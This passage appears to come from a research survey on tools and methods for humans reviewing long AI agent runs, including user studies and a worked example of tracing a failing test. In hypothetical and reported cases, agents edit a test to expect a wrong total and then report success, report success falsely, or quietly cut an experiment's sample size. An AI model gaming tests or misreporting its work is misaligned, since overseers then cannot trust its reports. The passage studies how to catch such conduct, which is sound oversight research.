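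Yan and colleagues watched eight experienced users work with VibeTrace. The users typically started in the conversation with the agent and turned to the overview of the task when something in the conversation raised a question. They used the overview to find the relevant part, then looked at single steps. Six of the eight still spent most of their time in the panel with the diagrams.

One user's session shows that a red icon can mark a harmless error, and that the cause of an error may only become clear in another step. His agent had to compare two design techniques and write a web page about them. One branch of the diagram had three red icons, and he looked at the details of each. The first was a web search that the service had refused because of too many requests, which did no harm because later searches worked. The second was a command that was too long, and the third was a call to a tool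 the agent didn't have. He then opened the last step, where the agent had written in its summary that it had no tool for writing files, which explained the second and third errors.

The main study of Atlas gives some evidence that asking questions also has limits. Each of the 14 participants reviewed two completed runs, which averaged 84 minutes and about 170 papers, hypotheses and other items. They used Atlas for one run and an ordinary workspace for the other, with a document viewer and a chat panel where they could question the agent or ask for summaries. On a 7-point scale for understanding the agent's decisions, the median rating was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. Thirteen participants also reported a lower workload with Atlas.

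The chat panel contained the same information about options the agent had rejected, but people often missed it. One said they had to ask more precise questions to get it there. This supports the paper's argument that asking questions works when people know what they want, but much less well when they still have to discover what deserves attention. However, the results are people's ratings of their own understanding, and the study did not check whether they had understood correctly. Atlas also included the chat panel, so the study tests the value of adding a tree and other displays to it. Three people found it easier to keep their place without these additions.

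None of these studies compared starting with an overview to starting with a search while keeping everything else the same. We know of no published experiment that does this for agent runs.

### Searching back from a failing test

Without such an experiment, an imagined run can illustrate the search-first pattern. An agent has to add a delivery charge to an online shop. The run has 140 steps, and at the end only `test_invoice_total` fails, a test that checks the total on an invoice.

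1. **Search.** The reviewer searches for the name of the test. It passed at step 58, failed at step 97 and failed every time after that. The reviewer takes step 97 as the focal item.
2. **Show context.** The software lists the steps that changed the files the test uses. The agent edited the invoice file at steps 41 and 88, and a file of shared money functions at step 72. The test still passed after step 41, so steps 72 and 88 are the suspects.
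3. **Read the suspects.** At step 88, the agent added the delivery charge to the invoice, as instructed. At step 72, it changed the shop's rounding, so that half a cent now rounds down instead of up. This affects every invoice and is the faulty edit.
4. **Expand on demand.** To find out why the agent changed the rounding, the reviewer makes step 72 the new focal item. The software brings in step 69, where a new test of the delivery charge failed, and step 66, where the agent wrote that test. The agent had expected a charge of 12.345 to round to 12.34, but under the shop's rule it should be 12.35.

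The reviewer has read six steps, whereas someone starting at the top would have to read 66 to reach the first mistake. The edit at step 72 broke the invoice test, but the agent would have had no reason to make that edit with a correct test at step 66, so step 66 is probably the decisive error.

Context in this example depends on files rather than step order, so step 72 counts as next to the failure at step 97. Software would find it harder to link step 72 back to step 69, because the two may share no file, and might have to rely on the agent's stated reason for the edit.

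Existing tools have some of the parts. Graphectory Viewer shows when an agent viewed or edited each file, and AgentStepper saves a copy of the code after each tool call. With saved copies, the reviewer could also check whether step 72 broke the invoice test by running the test on the code from just before and just after that step. Without a suspect, they could test a copy from halfway between steps 58 and 97 and keep halving the range. That would find the edit that broke the test in at most six runs, provided the test always gives the same result on the same code. It wouldn't find step 66, because the test still passed at that point.

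### When there is no failure to search for

The example depends on a visible failure. If the agent had changed the invoice test at step 98 to expect the wrong total, all tests would have passed and the agent would have reported success. A reviewer could still have searched for edits to existing tests, but only if they suspected that kind of mistake.

Searching a run for the word "error" is a poor way to find a bad step. Shu and colleagues show two coding agents solving the same task, one in 10 steps with no failed actions and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. A search would return many hits in the second run, although its final code passed the tests. Conversely, in the AgentStepper study, a tool reported success when the edit had failed, and the useful clue was a mismatch between the message and the code.

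In some runs, nothing visibly goes wrong. A researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because, as an expert, they thought the result looked suspicious. That result gave them a focal item to start from, which someone without their expertise would not have had.

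A reviewer can instead start with everything the agent changed, such as files, database entries and messages to other services. If a query over these changes is useful, a team can keep it as a permanent check. Huo and colleagues note that developers who inspect runs rarely turn what they check into automated tests. A rule that flags every edit to an existing test would have caught step 98 even if no one had suspected it.

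Omissions are the hardest case, because there may be no faulty step to find. Suppose the agent forgot an instruction not to apply the delivery charge to gift cards. A search for "gift card" would find only the instruction, which helps if the reviewer thinks to search for each requirement. But the search could mislead, because the agent might have handled gift cards under the name "voucher", or mentioned them in its reasoning and then done nothing.

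An overview can reveal some omissions, because it shows how much of each kind of work the agent did. Pilditch and colleagues used Transect on a run in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens while trying to produce a machine learning paper. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained work on hypotheses. A search for bad steps could easily have missed this gap. It was visible only because someone had defined categories for research activities such as work on hypotheses beforehand, so an overview also depends on knowing what might be missing.

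Software can also compare the task's requirements with the results. AgentGUI has a manager, a language model that breaks a task into criteria and looks for evidence that the agent met each one. In a test where small models had to produce 15 files, one audit by the manager raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. However, the manager ran only after a program had found that the task was incomplete, so the test didn't measure how often the manager would miss an omission or raise a false alarm.

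### When a language model runs the search

A reviewer doesn't need the right keywords if a language model does the searching. The reviewer could ask, "Did the agent change anything that other parts of the shop depend on?" A capable model might return step 72, even though the agent never described the edit in those words. It could also answer questions that require comparing two steps, such as whether the agent ever reported a success that the code doesn't support.

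Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study disagreed about whether searching the record in plain language could help. Three thought it could. Another thought it would add more "ambiguity [and] mismatch", since the model might interpret the question differently from how the person meant it.

A model can also search far more runs than a person could read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent to examine 2,184 runs. The researchers started with simple questions about problems such as failing to follow instructions or gaming the test, then refined them, usually into a full decision tree for when the model should flag a run. The main practical difficulty with plain-language search is that the first version of a question is often too vague, and someone has to read examples to improve it.

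Such a search returns a model's judgement rather than a fact about the text. If a keyword search for `git push` finds nothing, those words don't occur in the record, but if a model finds no sign that the agent published its code, it may have missed the command or not recognised it. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge can overstate its confidence and make errors that are hard to verify. Transect can repeat a judgement or use several models. However, several models may miss the same step for the same reason, and Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't prove the answer is right.

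If each hit links to its step, a reviewer can rule out a false one fairly quickly by opening the step. A list of steps is therefore more useful than a paragraph of conclusions.

A missed hit does more harm, and how much depends on the reviewer. Someone who knows that a run failed will notice that the answers don't explain the failure. They lose time, but they can ask another question or start reading. An auditor who isn't following up a complaint has no reason to continue after the answer "nothing suspicious". If a confident summary makes people more certain when they are wrong, as the checklists seemed to, the auditor may also become less likely to check.

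Suppose a team has 1,000 runs, and 138 of them contain a suspicious action, the share that Desai and colleagues found. If a model flags 80% of these 138 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 862, people have about 196 runs to read instead of 1,000. But about 28 of the 804 runs that the model didn't flag, or 3.5%, also contain a suspicious action.

The team would find these only by reading some of the cleared runs too. A random sample of 100 would contain three or four bad runs on average. If it contained none, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the cleared runs were bad, assuming the readers recognise a bad action when they see one. The readers would also need to work without relying on the same model's search, or they would probably miss the same steps.
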